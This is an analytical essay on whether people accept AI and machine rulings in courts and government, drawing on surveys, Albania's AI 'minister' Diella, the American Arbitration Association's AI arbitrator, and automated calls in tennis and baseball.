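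Less democratic countries are often poorer and younger, among other differences that could affect attitudes to AI. Kiss and Rosa-García took account of the population's age, sex and education, and of income per person. They also considered "AI literacy", which covers how much people know about AI, how able they feel to use it and whether they have had training. The table, based on their estimates, shows how much lower each attitude is in a country that scores five points higher for democracy.

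| Attitude | No other factors | Population and income | AI literacy | All factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of AI | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Perceived trustworthiness | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Trust in AI | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

Including all the factors removes between 60% and 75% of the original difference, and what remains for trust in AI is not statistically significant. The rest of the pattern is fairly robust. It persists with two other measures of democracy, with democracy scores from 2017 (before the recent AI boom), and without China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. Still, the full calculation uses eleven explanatory factors for only 47 countries, so the estimates could change considerably if the researchers added a few more countries or measured income differently.

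A larger difficulty is that a lack of democracy is not the same as a lack of trust. Gallup found more confidence in the courts in autocracies than in electoral democracies. Kiss and Rosa-García describe a survey by Pham and colleagues of 4,004 people in eight European countries. Respondents in countries the democracy index classes as "flawed" democracies reported more trust in government bodies and a more positive attitude to AI than those in full democracies. If people in less democratic countries report more trust in the authorities, their greater acceptance of AI is no evidence that distrust drives people to machines. Their acceptance could even come from trust in the authorities that extends to technology.

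Kiss and Rosa-García propose that people who have lived with unexplained official decisions may get used to them and stop expecting reasons. Such people may also have learned to defer to authority, or they may defend the system they live under because that is more comfortable than resenting it. These explanations also have little to do with substitution. In each case, people accept the machine because they expect little of any decider, and a government could easily mistake this resignation for approval.

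Censorship is another possible reason. A government that promotes AI can keep the technology's failures out of the news, and people may be reluctant to criticise it in a survey. Excluding four authoritarian countries reduces this concern but does not remove it, since milder pressure exists in many others. Online surveys also miss people without internet access. In poorer countries, that probably leaves out many of the people who know least about AI, whom the OECD found to be especially sceptical.

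Finally, this survey was about AI in general, and someone who happily uses a chatbot for homework may still object to one deciding a custody dispute.

#### When surveys ask about decisions

In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked nationally representative samples in six countries whether a human or an algorithm should make each of ten decisions, most of which involved serious risks. A strong majority chose the human in every country. A brief account of the data behind the algorithm reduced that majority by 11 percentage points, while a brief account of the human's expertise raised it by only 3.

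The main result was the same in all six countries. If national distrust were enough to turn people to machines, one might expect people in at least one country to prefer them. But six countries are too few to rule out such an effect, and participants made choices about risk in general rather than about courts.

People are more evenly divided when the machine has a smaller role and the decision is routine. In the OECD's 2024 survey on social risks, 40% of people thought that using AI to help process and approve applications for social programmes was good for users, 25% thought it was not, and 30% were unsure. This is closer to a ruling than what most surveys ask about, because approving a benefit is an authoritative decision about a person. But "help process" suggests that humans would share the decision with the AI, and it is unclear how many people would still support its use if it decided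 alone.

### Why individuals and countries can give opposite answers

Trusting people can be keener on AI than distrustful people in every country, even though the countries with less trust are keener on average. In a hypothetical example, 70% of people in country H trust the government, but only 30% in country L do.

| | Share who trust the government | Approval of AI among them | Approval of AI among the rest | Overall approval |
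|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country H | 70% | 50% | 30% | 44% |
| Country L | 30% | 70% | 50% | 56% |

The overall figures are weighted averages:

- Country H: 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 30% = 44%
- Country L: 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 50% = 56%

In both countries, people who trust the government are 20 points more likely to approve of AI, as spillover predicts. But a researcher who saw only the last column would find more approval in the low-trust country and might conclude that distrust makes people want machines. This would be an ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring how individuals behave from group averages.

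Country L has higher approval because something other than trust makes everyone there 20 points more favourable to AI. It might have a younger population, a fast-growing economy, more people who use AI at work, or a press that never reports AI's failures. Its lower trust reduces its approval. If trust in country L rose to 70%, approval would rise to 64% (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50%). If trust in country H fell to 30%, approval would fall to 36% (0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 30%). This assumes that the link between trust and approval within each country is causal, so that people who gain or lose trust come to think like those who already trust or distrust the government.

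Pooling the two countries would also mislead, though less obviously. If researchers interviewed 100 people in each and ignored nationality, 56% of those who trust the government would approve of AI, compared with 44% of the others. The difference would shrink from 20 points to 12 because many of the distrustful people live in the country where approval of AI is higher. The OECD's regression avoids this by comparing people only with others in their own country.

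Comparing people within a country is more useful to a government that is losing its people's trust than comparing countries. When trust falls in Norway, some Norwegians move from the trusting group to the distrustful one, but the country's income, schools and newspapers stay much as they were, so Norway does not come to resemble Mexico.

Comparisons within countries also have confounds. In NCSC's poll, voters under 30 had a better opinion of state courts than older voters, and in the OECD's survey people of that age were much less sceptical of government AI. Age alone could therefore produce a link between trusting courts and liking court software. Bad experiences could too, since someone wrongly accused of fraud because of a benefits agency's software has good reason to distrust both the agency and the software. The resulting correlation would look like spillover from one to the other, even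 though a single event caused both kinds of distrust.

### What if people think officials are corrupt?

Experiments can avoid some of these problems by changing what participants believe about an official. In *Perceived corruption reduces algorithm aversion* (2024), the marketing researcher Noah Castelo reported that people are less averse to algorithms when they perceive corruption, as the substitution hypothesis predicts.

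This supports the hypothesis, but not conclusively. As in the invented bribery scandal, people may become less averse to the machine only because they think worse of the human.

Corruption might plausibly also improve their opinion of the machine itself. In other experiments, people preferred an AI to a human for jobs that involve making sure others follow existing rules, because they thought the AI had no ulterior motives. Corruption is mainly a problem of motives, since a clerk who wants a bribe knows the rule but has a reason to ignore it. A decision-maker without such a motive is an obvious remedy, but it would do less for a court whose main failing is delay or poor legal reasoning.

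Whether people should trust a machine more than a corrupt official depends largely on how far up the corruption goes. Replacing a clerk who takes bribes with software removes the problem if the rest of the office is honest, because people then have no reason to suspect the software. But if the minister who buys the software takes bribes too, people should also distrust the software.

Political disagreement can have a similar effect to corruption. In experiments on AI in policy-making, liberals and conservatives (in the American sense) each accepted AI more when the policy leaned toward the other side. Each group apparently welcomed AI as a way to disrupt arrangements it disliked. Participants also rated the AI itself as more impartial in these cases, so the effect goes beyond a loss of faith in humans.

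For courts, this suggests that some support for machine rulings would depend on who controls the bench. Trust in the American federal judiciary has fallen much further among Democrats than among the wider public, so Democrats might now be more open to a machine than Republicans are. If the balance on the Supreme Court changed, the parties could swap positions even if the machine stayed the same. The machine's authority, if based on this support, would not outlast the political situation that produced it, and the side it ruled against would have the least reason to respect its rulings.

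### An international court as the substitute

People who distrust their national courts sometimes already have an alternative in an international court. Engst and Gschwend, in *Trust Without Commitment*, studied attitudes to the European Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, in eight member states. Some of these are "backsliding" democracies, where elected governments have weakened the checks on their own power. In these countries, which include Hungary and Poland, people trusted the European court markedly more than their own courts.

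This is a kind of substitution, and it shows that people who distrust some judges can still trust others. But the European court sits in Luxembourg, and no single government can choose its members or rewrite its rules. People in Budapest who think their own courts are under political control have a good reason to trust it more. They would not have that reason to trust an AI system that the Hungarian government bought for the Hungarian courts.

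Engst and Gschwend also asked participants to choose between possible reforms of the court. Those who trusted it most were still willing to support reforms that made it less independent and gave more power to the elected European Parliament. The researchers conclude that people turn to the court because it is useful to them, not because they are committed to judicial independence.

The result fits the distinction between preferring a decider and believing that it has a right to rule, though a less cynical reading is that someone might support an elected parliament out of a commitment to democracy. People who see an institution as legitimate should want to protect it even when it is inconvenient. If people will not protect the independence of a court that they trust and that has existed since the 1950s, they are unlikely to defend a new machine once it starts ruling against them.

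### Courts where distrust is most severe

The hypotheses matter most in countries where people have to bribe court staff, wait years for a hearing or fear a judge's political connections. Evidence from such places is scarce. *Artificial intelligence and access to justice in fragile and conflict-affected situations* (Walsh and de Klerk Wolters, 2026) draws on more than thirty interviews and a wide range of earlier research. It reports signs that AI can reduce costs and delays in justice systems around the world, but treats AI's effect on public trust as an open question.

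The experiments on machine rulings come mainly from rich countries. Even the American ones may understate today's distrust, because Chen and colleagues gathered their data before most of the fall in confidence that Gallup recorded. Americans who distrust the courts complain of politics, money and unequal treatment, which differ from petty corruption such as having to pay a clerk to find one's file.

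Conditions in fragile states could make people either more or less willing to accept machine rulings. Where courts hardly function, a machine could more easily do better, and people with no realistic chance of a hearing might accept almost any impartial decision. However, Walsh and de Klerk Wolters point out that such countries often combine high corruption with weak data protection and little accountability. These conditions would give citizens good reason to suspect a court's software.

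People may also have no opportunity to accept or reject AI in court. A UNESCO survey from late 2023, cited by Walsh and de Klerk Wolters, covered judges, prosecutors and other judicial professionals in 96 countries. It found that 44% of respondents said they used ChatGPT in their work, while fewer than 10% had received any guidelines on using AI. In fragile states, some of this is "shadow AI", or informal, unregulated use. If a judge quietly asks a chatbot to draft a ruling, the litigant sees only the judge's signature, and researchers can no longer study public attitudes to judges and to machines separately. A later scandal could discredit both.

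### Which hypothesis has more support?

The evidence on how people regard AI in government favours spillover over substitution. In the OECD's survey and in both Britain and Japan, people who distrusted the government were less favourable to its AI. Substitution predicts the opposite, which none of these surveys found. The effect is small, though. Pickering and colleagues measured trust in government on a seven-point scale. A two-point fall would be a serious political crisis, but the unadjusted pattern in their data implies that support for administrative AI would drop by only 0.15 to 0.27 points on a five-point scale.

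The evidence for substitution is stronger when people compare a machine with a specific human they have reason to distrust. This is the natural reading of the research on corruption and the experiments in which participants rejected a biased official. Most of this evidence is about whether people prefer a machine to a human. Only a few results suggest that people view the machine itself more favorably, such as the small rise in acceptance that Ludwig and colleagues found among Germans and the higher impartiality ratings from people who disliked a policy.

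The two hypotheses are compatible if they describe distrust of different things. Distrust of a person can benefit the machine that takes that person's place, while distrust of an institution tends to count against the machine because the institution chooses it, pays for it and carries out its rulings. The same litigant might prefer a program to the local judge and also believe that the justice ministry has rigged the program. This explanation fits the results but is a conjecture, since the surveys were about government as a whole and the experiments were mostly about individual decision-makers.

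The differences between countries do not favour either hypothesis. Nor do the surveys of court users and voters, because they don't compare how people who trust judges and people who distrust them would respond to the same machine ruling. The case for spillover in courts therefore rests on an analogy with other parts of government. Courts might be different, because people may see judges as more independent of the state than civil servants and so find it easier to blame a judge without blaming the system.

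If the conjecture is right, a discredited government would gain least from running a machine judge itself. It would do better to hand the machine to an independent body that people trust, as some Hungarians and Poles trust the European Court of Justice in Luxembourg. But a country that has such a body, and a government willing not to interfere with it, could also let that body appoint human judges.

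## What happened when machines were given rulings to make in Albania, arbitration and sport?

In September 2025, Albania's government gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and promised that Diella would clean up public tenders, in which companies compete for government contracts. The government kept control of the system, which a state agency under the prime minister had built. Three months later, prosecutors accused that agency's leaders of rigging tenders.

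Arbitration and sport have gone further in practice. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit body that settles disputes outside the courts, offers an "AI arbitrator" for some construction cases. Professional tennis lets cameras and software settle whether a ball was in or out, and professional baseball lets them settle whether a pitch was a ball or a strike. People in all these cases have money, contracts or matches at stake, while participants in experiments usually don't.

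| Case | Who makes the final decision? | Who controls the machine? | Did the people it rules on agree to it? | Can outsiders spot an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albanian tenders | A human commission | The government | Only by choosing to bid | The government promises an audit trail |
| Construction arbitration | A human arbitrator | The arbitration association | Yes, both sides opt in | Rarely, since the process is private |
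| Tennis line calls | The machine | The organisers and their supplier | Only by entering the tournament | Yes, if the error is large |
| Baseball strike calls | The machine, if a player challenges the umpire | The league and its supplier | Player representatives had a minority of the votes | Yes, if the error is large |

Only the sports machines make machine rulings in the full sense. The arbitration system produces hybrid decisions, and Diella seems to have decided nothing.

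### A minister for public tenders

Prime Minister Edi Rama announced Diella's appointment on 11 September 2025. According to *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), by the law firm Akin Gump, Diella's job was to assess every bid independently and objectively. Rama said this would help make Albania "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption".

Corruption was a real problem in Albania. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026), a policy paper for the civil society group European Movement Albania, cites data showing that 30 former high officials had faced prosecution in corruption cases and 10 officials had been convicted. Transparency International ranks the country 91st of 182 on its index of perceived corruption. The European Union, which Albania hopes to join by 2030, is pressing it to tackle corruption.

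Diella had launched in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website through which Albanians obtain most public services. It helped people apply for documents online, which is a very different task from deciding who wins a contract. This help may reduce petty corruption, because clerks can't ask for bribes from applicants they never meet.

Parliament barely discussed the change. Fortune (2025) reported that opposition lawmakers banged on their tables until the speaker ended the debate on the government's programme after 25 minutes. They boycotted the vote, and the programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber. The opposition said the government would use Diella to hide corruption, but did not explain how.

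Diella's legal position was less novel than its title, because a human politician answered for it from the start. A decree of 19 September made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of Diella's virtual ministry, according to *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions. The group concluded that Diella was "not really part of the government".

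### Has Diella ever decided a tender?

The evidence suggests that Diella has not taken over final procurement decisions. In a speech published on the Albanian Government's website, Rama told procurement officials that "the final decision will continue to be made by the competent commission", using information that Diella provides. So even when the system works as planned, it will produce hybrid decisions.

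Those plans were still at an early stage in mid-2026. European Movement Albania's *Working Group for Chapter 5* (2026) summarises a public meeting on 18 June at which an official of the Public Procurement Agency described them. A law in force since March 2024 allows AI in procurement. The government expected to use AI to estimate contract values, draft technical specifications, evaluate bids, run electronic auctions, handle complaints and manage contracts. But these functions depend on a new electronic procurement system, and the state had only just approved the requirements for buying one.

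In September 2026 the government was still planning to bring AI into procurement. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aimed to do so by autumn 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. That was well behind Rama's earlier prediction, reported by Tirfax News, that AI would power 95% of the procurement process by 2026.

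Two claims suggest otherwise. In the speech to procurement officials, Rama also said that the move to AI was at an "advanced stage" and that a very high share of the work no longer involved people. In December 2025, experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations found that the AI ministry had made tender decisions more efficient and impartial, according to *Albania created "Diella" to fight corruption*, an article in the Kosovan newspaper Koha. It is hard to see how Diella could have done this, since in June 2026 the state was still preparing to buy the system that would let it take part in tender decisions. Albania already ran its tenders electronically, so the experts may have credited Diella with the benefits of ordinary digitisation.

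Diella therefore offers some evidence about what happens to a government's promise of impartial software when the public body behind the software falls under suspicion, but not about how people respond to a machine's rulings.

### The case against the agency's leaders

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella and runs e-Albania and much of the state's other digital infrastructure. In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors obtained measures against eight people, including house arrest for AKSHI's director and deputy director. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported that prosecutors suspected both of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated the agency's tenders. The two businessmen whom prosecutors called the group's leaders had evaded arrest.

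Asked about the case in January 2026, Rama said "we have to wait and see". French police arrested one of the businessmen on 24 July, after he flew a light aircraft into restricted airspace near a nuclear power station. Albanian police caught the other on 26 August. By then prosecutors had examined 19 tenders worth up to about €59 million in total, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). A court had approved the seizure of assets worth more than €40 million, though an appeal court later rejected part of the prosecutors' requests.

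The investigation has since widened. In October, AKSHI's former director had to report to prosecutors twice a month and the former state intelligence chief was under house arrest, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*. On 10 November, Albanian Daily News' *Former Albanian Intelligence Chief Faces Two Additional Charges in AKSHI Investigation* (2026) reported that the former intelligence chief faced further charges of corruption and money laundering. Investigators were still tracing payments, and the allegations remain unproven.

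None of this shows that anyone tampered with Diella. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. But AKSHI also led the working group that wrote the requirements for the new procurement system. The accused leaders no longer run the agency, but it is still helping to design the machine meant to prevent such accusations.

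### Would an honest machine have stopped the fraud?

Even if Diella had been evaluating bids all along without interference, it would probably have missed most of what the prosecutors allege, because the alleged fraud took place before the bids arrived or after the result came out. Tirana Times' *Secret tenders, violence and kidnappings* (2025), a report by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, describes how the alleged scheme worked.

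One weakness was the price ceiling, which officials set by averaging cost estimates from several companies that could then bid for the work. In a hypothetical example, a job should cost €1 million, but three companies quote €1.8 million, €2 million and €2.2 million. The ceiling is then €2 million, and a bid of €1.9 million appears to save the public 5%. Software that correctly compared the bids with each other and with the ceiling would still choose that bid.

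Prosecutors say that AKSHI classified some tenders as secret without good reason, so that only companies with a security certificate could compete. The agency then disqualified rivals who had offered a lower price. A machine that correctly applied the stated entry requirements would have disqualified them too.

In August 2025, a month before Diella's promotion, men posing as investigators allegedly kidnapped a businessman who kept appealing against AKSHI's decisions and threatened him until he agreed to withdraw his complaint. A program that handles complaints would have recorded only the withdrawal.

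AI could help with some of this if officials used it earlier in the process. It could compare companies' quotes with the price of similar work elsewhere, or flag tenders that demand a security certificate for no obvious purpose. The Media and Information Agency's *Albania records positive progress in Public Procurement* explains that the government also wants Diella to collect bidders' details from more than 40 public registries, so that officials can no longer tamper with bidders' paperwork. That would remove an opportunity for corruption.

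But a system that learns normal prices from past tenders will treat inflated prices as normal. Brojka warns that a model trained on data containing hidden corruption would keep favouring the same companies and help legitimise the result. A company that loses a rigged tender can now accuse the officials who ran it, but it might find it harder to persuade anyone that something was wrong if software had applied the officials' rules without error.

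Rama responds to such worries by saying that every step will leave a record and that anyone can check the process by hand. This would be a considerable improvement if it happened. According to European Movement Albania's summary of the June meeting, Brojka thinks that Albanian institutions have little capacity to audit algorithms, and that the law doesn't specify what kind of technology they may use or who is responsible for it. The government also presumably wouldn't open the records of secret tenders to everyone.

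No published polling seems to compare Albanians' views of Diella before and after the arrests. The protests in parliament came before the arrests, from politicians who would probably have opposed any flagship policy of Rama's. So the case doesn't show whether distrust of AKSHI spread to its software, as the spillover hypothesis predicts, or whether some Albanians now want a machine more because the officials look worse.

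Software that made court rulings would control only the final stage of the process. It would still work from charges that prosecutors choose, evidence that police collect and rules that politicians write. If any of these are corrupt, even impartial software will consistently produce rulings that reflect the corruption.

### How the AI arbitrator handles a case

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private arbitrator settle their dispute and to be bound by the decision, called an award. The American Arbitration Association has run such cases since 1926. Its AI arbitrator became available on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. The association trained the system on its own past construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only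 Construction Cases* (2025).

Suppose a builder claims $80,000 for extra work, and the owner of the building replies that nobody approved it. The association describes the following process on the product page for the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*:

1. The builder and the owner both agree to use the AI arbitrator. If either refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration.
2. Each side submits a statement of its position, with its evidence and the legal authorities it relies on.
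3. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and law. Each side confirms that the summary is correct or edits it.
4. The AI produces an account of the whole case, with a timeline, both sides' positions and the main issues. The parties can comment on it, and their comments go to the human arbitrator.
5. The AI summarises the key issues for the arbitrator, who can edit the summaries. It then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can respond with feedback.
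6. The AI drafts an award.
7. The arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary, and issues the final award.

The third and fourth steps let a builder who worries that nobody has read the file see in writing how the system has understood the claim, and correct any misunderstanding before anyone decides. Many litigants never get this chance. It is a form of voice, and it could matter a good deal to someone who goes on to lose. It may also catch factual mistakes early, since the parties know the facts better than anyone else.

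After the fourth step, the parties see neither the AI's analysis of the issues nor its draft award. Human arbitrators don't normally show the parties their drafts either. But the builder in the example cannot tell whether the arbitrator thought hard about the approval question or accepted the AI's answer.

The American Arbitration Association insists that a human makes the decision. It advertises "100% Human Judgment" and describes the AI as mainly a tool for analysis and summary. Yet its October 2025 explanation, *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, states that the system analyses evidence, applies the law and drafts a proposed award with citations to the record. That is most of what an arbitrator does in a case without witnesses. The human is responsible for finding any errors in the draft, which human reviewers have often done badly in experiments.

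The association could show how much the arbitrators contribute by publishing how often they change who wins, how often they change the amount, and how long they spend on each file.

### Who uses it, and do they trust it?

The association says the AI arbitrator resolves disputes 20–25% faster and cuts costs by at least 35%. These figures warrant caution, partly because the association sells the service. It published almost the same figures on 13 October 2025, three weeks before the launch, and attributed them to early testing. It now calls them early results, but does not say on its product page how many real cases they cover or what it compared them with. Simple cases cost less anyway, so a fair comparison would need ordinary arbitrations of similarly simple disputes.

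The product page also has no count of cases filed or awards issued, so uptake is unclear. It would be just as useful to know how often one side wanted the AI arbitrator and the other refused, though frequent refusals would not necessarily indicate distrust of AI. An owner facing a builder's strong claim, for example, might refuse in order to delay the decision.

In September 2026, the American Arbitration Association published a survey with the legal research company Jus Mundi, *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026). Arbitration professionals who regularly use AI reported significantly more trust in it than those who do not. Using AI may have increased their trust, as the title implies, or those who already trusted it may have been more likely to use it. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same professionals from before they started using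 AI.

The survey is also poor evidence of acceptance because it covered arbitrators and lawyers, who work with the technology, rather than the builder and the owner, who have to live with the award. The most useful evidence, which the association is well placed to collect, would come from asking both parties how fair the procedure was after they know who won, and comparing the losers' answers with those of losers in ordinary arbitrations.

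Even a very good result would transfer poorly to courts, because both sides here choose the machine, which excludes people who would object to it. Criminal defendants and tenants sued by their landlords have no such choice, so any average across court users would include those who object. The disputes here are also between businesses over money, and the association itself considers complex or subjective cases unsuitable for now.

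Consent could become less meaningful as the service spreads. A construction company can weigh its options once a dispute has arisen, but if businesses began to write the AI arbitrator into standard contracts, a customer might "agree" to it years before any dispute and without reading the clause. Mistakes would also be hard to correct. American courts can overturn an arbitrator's award only on narrow grounds, such as corruption, clear bias or going beyond the powers the parties had granted. An ordinary mistake of fact or law usually stands, whether it began with the person or the software.

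### Tennis without line judges

Tennis gives machines more authority than any arbitration body does. In electronic line calling, cameras around the court track the ball, and software combines their views to calculate where it landed. If the ball is out, a recorded voice announces it at once. The men's tour adopted the system for all its tournaments in 2025, as did Wimbledon, ending 147 years of human line judges there. The French Open kept its line judges.

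The machine's errors are normally small. In the 2000s the makers of Hawk-Eye, the best-known system, gave its average error as 3.6 millimetres. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans objected in 2008 that television animations of the bounce made every verdict look exact. Their example was a shot by Rafael Nadal in the 2007 Wimbledon final, which the system showed as in by one millimetre. Nadal's opponent, Roger Federer, was sure it was out and asked the umpire to switch the machine off.

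A rough calculation gives Federer some support. If the errors follow a bell curve with an average size of 3.6 millimetres, a ball measured as one millimetre in will actually be in only about 59% of the time. At ten millimetres, the figure is about 99%. The machine's closest calls are therefore little better than a coin toss, while the rest are almost always right. If the errors favour neither player, this may still be a fair way to settle a point, and it ends the argument. But players who accept the closest calls because they believe the machine is exact are mistaken about its accuracy.

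Before full automation, tennis used the system only when a player challenged a human call, and roughly three challenges in ten succeeded. That figure isn't the line judges' overall error rate, because players challenged only a few close calls and sometimes used a spare challenge in hope or to get a rest.

### Wimbledon, July 2025

The most conspicuous failure came on 6 July 2025, when Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was playing Sonay Kartal on Centre Court. At 4–4 in the first set, Pavlyuchenkova needed one more point to win the game. Kartal hit a ball that landed clearly beyond the baseline, but the machine made no call. The umpire stopped play and ordered the point replayed. Pavlyuchenkova lost the replayed point and then the game, though she went on to win the match.

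The All England Club, which runs Wimbledon, said that operators had switched off the tracking on part of the court by mistake. The system missed three calls while it was off. The umpire, who had not been told of any problem, made two of them. The club apologised and changed the system so that operators could no longer switch off the tracking by hand. Two days later, the system wrongly announced a fault in the middle of a rally between Taylor Fritz and Karen Khachanov because it had not registered the start of the point.

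Pavlyuchenkova told the umpire that "they stole the game from me", and complained afterwards that the umpire should have made the call. Television viewers could see that the ball was out, and so presumably could the umpire. But line calls were no longer part of the umpire's job. The rules gave them to the machine, and when it failed the procedure was to replay the point.

Some players already had doubts. The British players Emma Raducanu and Jack Draper had questioned the machine's calls earlier in the tournament, after losing their matches. In Madrid that spring, Alexander Zverev photographed a mark on the clay that seemed to show a ball landing out after the machine had called it in, and he received a warning for unsporting conduct. Officials regard such marks as unreliable evidence against the system.

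These complaints are too few, and too closely tied to lost points, to show how players in general regard the machine. Defeated players complained about line judges too. Quotations from press conferences can't show whether opinions changed after 6 July. That would require surveying the same players, or at least a random group, before and after that date. Matches continued and the players obeyed the calls, but players who want prize money and ranking points have little choice but to comply.

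The club did not bring back the line judges after the error. Its officials argued that people had long asked why Wimbledon was slower than other tournaments to adopt the more accurate technology. This response is better evidence of how institutions behave than of what the public thinks. An organisation can survive a visible machine error if the audience remembers earlier human errors and the fault is simple to explain and quick to repair. If court software misread a statute, the fault would seldom be simple to explain or quick to repair.

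### Baseball's appeal to a machine

In Major League Baseball, a human umpire still decides whether a pitch the batter does not swing at is a strike, meaning it passed through an imaginary box above home plate. Since the 2026 season, the league has let players appeal these calls to a machine. Each team starts a game with two challenges and keeps any that succeed. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge, and they must do so immediately and without advice from the bench. The stadium screen then shows where the ball went, and the machine's ruling is final.

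This reverses the usual order of a hybrid decision, because a person rules first and appeals go to the machine. It also gives players limited control, since they choose which decisions to challenge.

The league tested the system in 288 spring training games in 2025. Teams made 4.1 challenges a game on average, and 52.2% of them overturned the umpire's call. Each challenge took about 14 seconds. Catchers were right 56% of the time, batters 50% and pitchers 41%, perhaps because the catcher has the best view.

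Independent tallies suggest that umpires call about 94% of pitches correctly, which means about nine mistakes in a game where the umpire judges 150 pitches. At the rates in the trial, challenges would correct about two of them (4.1 × 0.522 = 2.1). The rest would stand, including some that the machine could easily have corrected. The league evidently decided that it was enough to fix the mistakes players care about most.

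Fans seem to like the compromise. In a league survey during the trial, 72% said the system had improved their experience. The league had also surveyed people in the minor leagues, which tried both the challenge system and one where the machine called every pitch.

| Preferred way to call pitches | Team personnel | Fans |
|---|---|---|
| Umpire, with challenges to the machine | 61% | 47% |
| Machine calls every pitch | 11% | 30% |
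| Umpire alone | 28% | 23% |

More than three-quarters of the fans wanted the machine to have some role, but fewer than a third wanted it to make every call. This is consistent with the experiments in which people preferred human officials working with a computer. But fans may enjoy challenges for the drama, and team personnel have a professional interest in the umpire's errors. A good catcher can make a bad pitch look like a strike, a skill that would be useless if the machine made every call. The surveys also came from the league promoting the system, and they don't show how opinion would change after a failure like Wimbledon's in an important game.

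The players consented only indirectly, through four seats on the committee that approved the rule. Team owners had six representatives and umpires had one, so the owners could have outvoted everyone else. The players still had more say than defendants are likely to get over a court's software. They also know the rule before the season begins, and over many games each team can expect the machine's rulings to help it about as often as they hurt it.

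### Why a strike is easier to judge than a case

Accuracy in baseball depends on a strike zone that the league had to define for the machine. The traditional rulebook places the top of the zone halfway between the batter's shoulders and the top of the trousers, and the bottom just below the kneecap. Umpires interpreted this with some freedom, but the software needs exact numbers, so the league set the top at 53.5% of the batter's height and the bottom at 27%. For a six-foot batter, the zone runs from 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground. The league tried other dimensions in the minor leagues before settling on these.

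An umpire whom the machine "corrects" may therefore have followed the old rule reasonably well. The league redefined the strike zone so that a machine could measure it, and the machine then applied the new definition more accurately than people do. This does little harm in baseball, because one sensible strike zone is about as good as another and both teams play under the same one.

Judges ask whether a driver took reasonable care or whether a parent can look after a child. Someone would have to define "reasonable" in numbers before a machine could measure it as a camera measures a pitch, and a court that did so would be making law. An AI system that reads documents can apply the vague word directly, as the AI arbitrator presumably does with construction contracts, but then its ruling can't be checked against a replay.

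The evidence from sport is most relevant to the small part of legal work that has a measurable answer. A convicted person could challenge a judge's count of days already spent in jail, or a claimant could challenge an official's calculation of a benefit, and a program could settle either in seconds. As in baseball, the human would decide first and the person affected would choose whether to appeal to the machine. But a claimant, unlike a baseball team, may not know there is anything to challenge.

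## If people accept machine rulings, is that enough to hand judgment over?

Most baseball fans are happy for a machine to settle disputed pitches, and a court might one day win similar approval for its software. It would be tempting to treat that approval as permission to let the software judge. The argument would run as follows:

1. People think some machine procedures are fair, such as those with a hearing and specific reasons.
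2. People who think a procedure is fair accept its rulings, even when they lose.
3. If people accept a decider's rulings, the decider has the right to make them.
4. A court may therefore hand judgment to a machine that follows such a procedure.

Few people would defend the argument when it is stated this simply, but anyone who cites fairness ratings as a reason to adopt machine rulings relies on something like it.

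The first claim is partly true. A hearing and clear reasons make a machine seem fairer, though not as fair as a judge who offers both. The second claim is less well supported, because the evidence that fair treatment leads real litigants to accept defeat concerns human authorities.

The third claim is the weakest, because it infers justified legitimacy from perceived legitimacy. Suppose defendants accept a bail program because the court told them it is right 95% of the time, when the true figure is 70%. They would withdraw their acceptance if they knew, so that acceptance can hardly give the program a right to jail them. One person's acceptance also doesn't bind another. If 80 of 100 tenants are content for a machine to decide evictions, the other 20 can still lose their homes through a process they didn't accept.

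The argument is stronger if it counts only informed acceptance, expressed through a democratic process. Defendants don't personally consent to human judges either, and a legislature that understood a program's error rate could approve its use just as it sets up a court. Canada's Federal Court has taken a step in this direction. It would not use AI to make rulings without first consulting the public, according to Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada’s courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*.

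Public acceptance is a much stronger reason to hand judgment over when people are well informed, but a well-informed majority can still approve a court that treats a minority badly. Constitutions guarantee fair trials partly for that reason. Acceptance matters because a court that people ignore cannot settle disputes, but a machine's right to rule also depends on how well it decides, who answers for its mistakes and whether the losers can challenge its rulings.

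### A hearing that changes nothing

John Smith lost in every version of Chen and colleagues' stories, so having a hearing never helped him, but participants still rated the machine as fairer when he had one. They could reasonably assume that a hearing might have helped. But a court could get the same higher rating by holding hearings and ignoring everything people said, or by adding a human reviewer who signs whatever the machine produces.

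Defenders of machine rulings can reply that human courts use similar methods. Judges wear robes and let people speak even when the result is hardly in doubt. The review *Man and machine* cites a 1975 study of judges who said they weighed many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A defendant's own words probably changed little there. A hearing may still be worth having when it changes nothing, because sending someone to prison without letting them speak is disrespectful in itself.

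The reply exposes a double standard, but it doesn't show that acceptance is enough. If an empty hearing gives a machine no authority, it gives a judge none either, so the judge's authority must come from something else, such as lawful appointment and the possibility of appeal. The relational account of procedural justice also gives reasons to doubt that a machine can show respect by listening.

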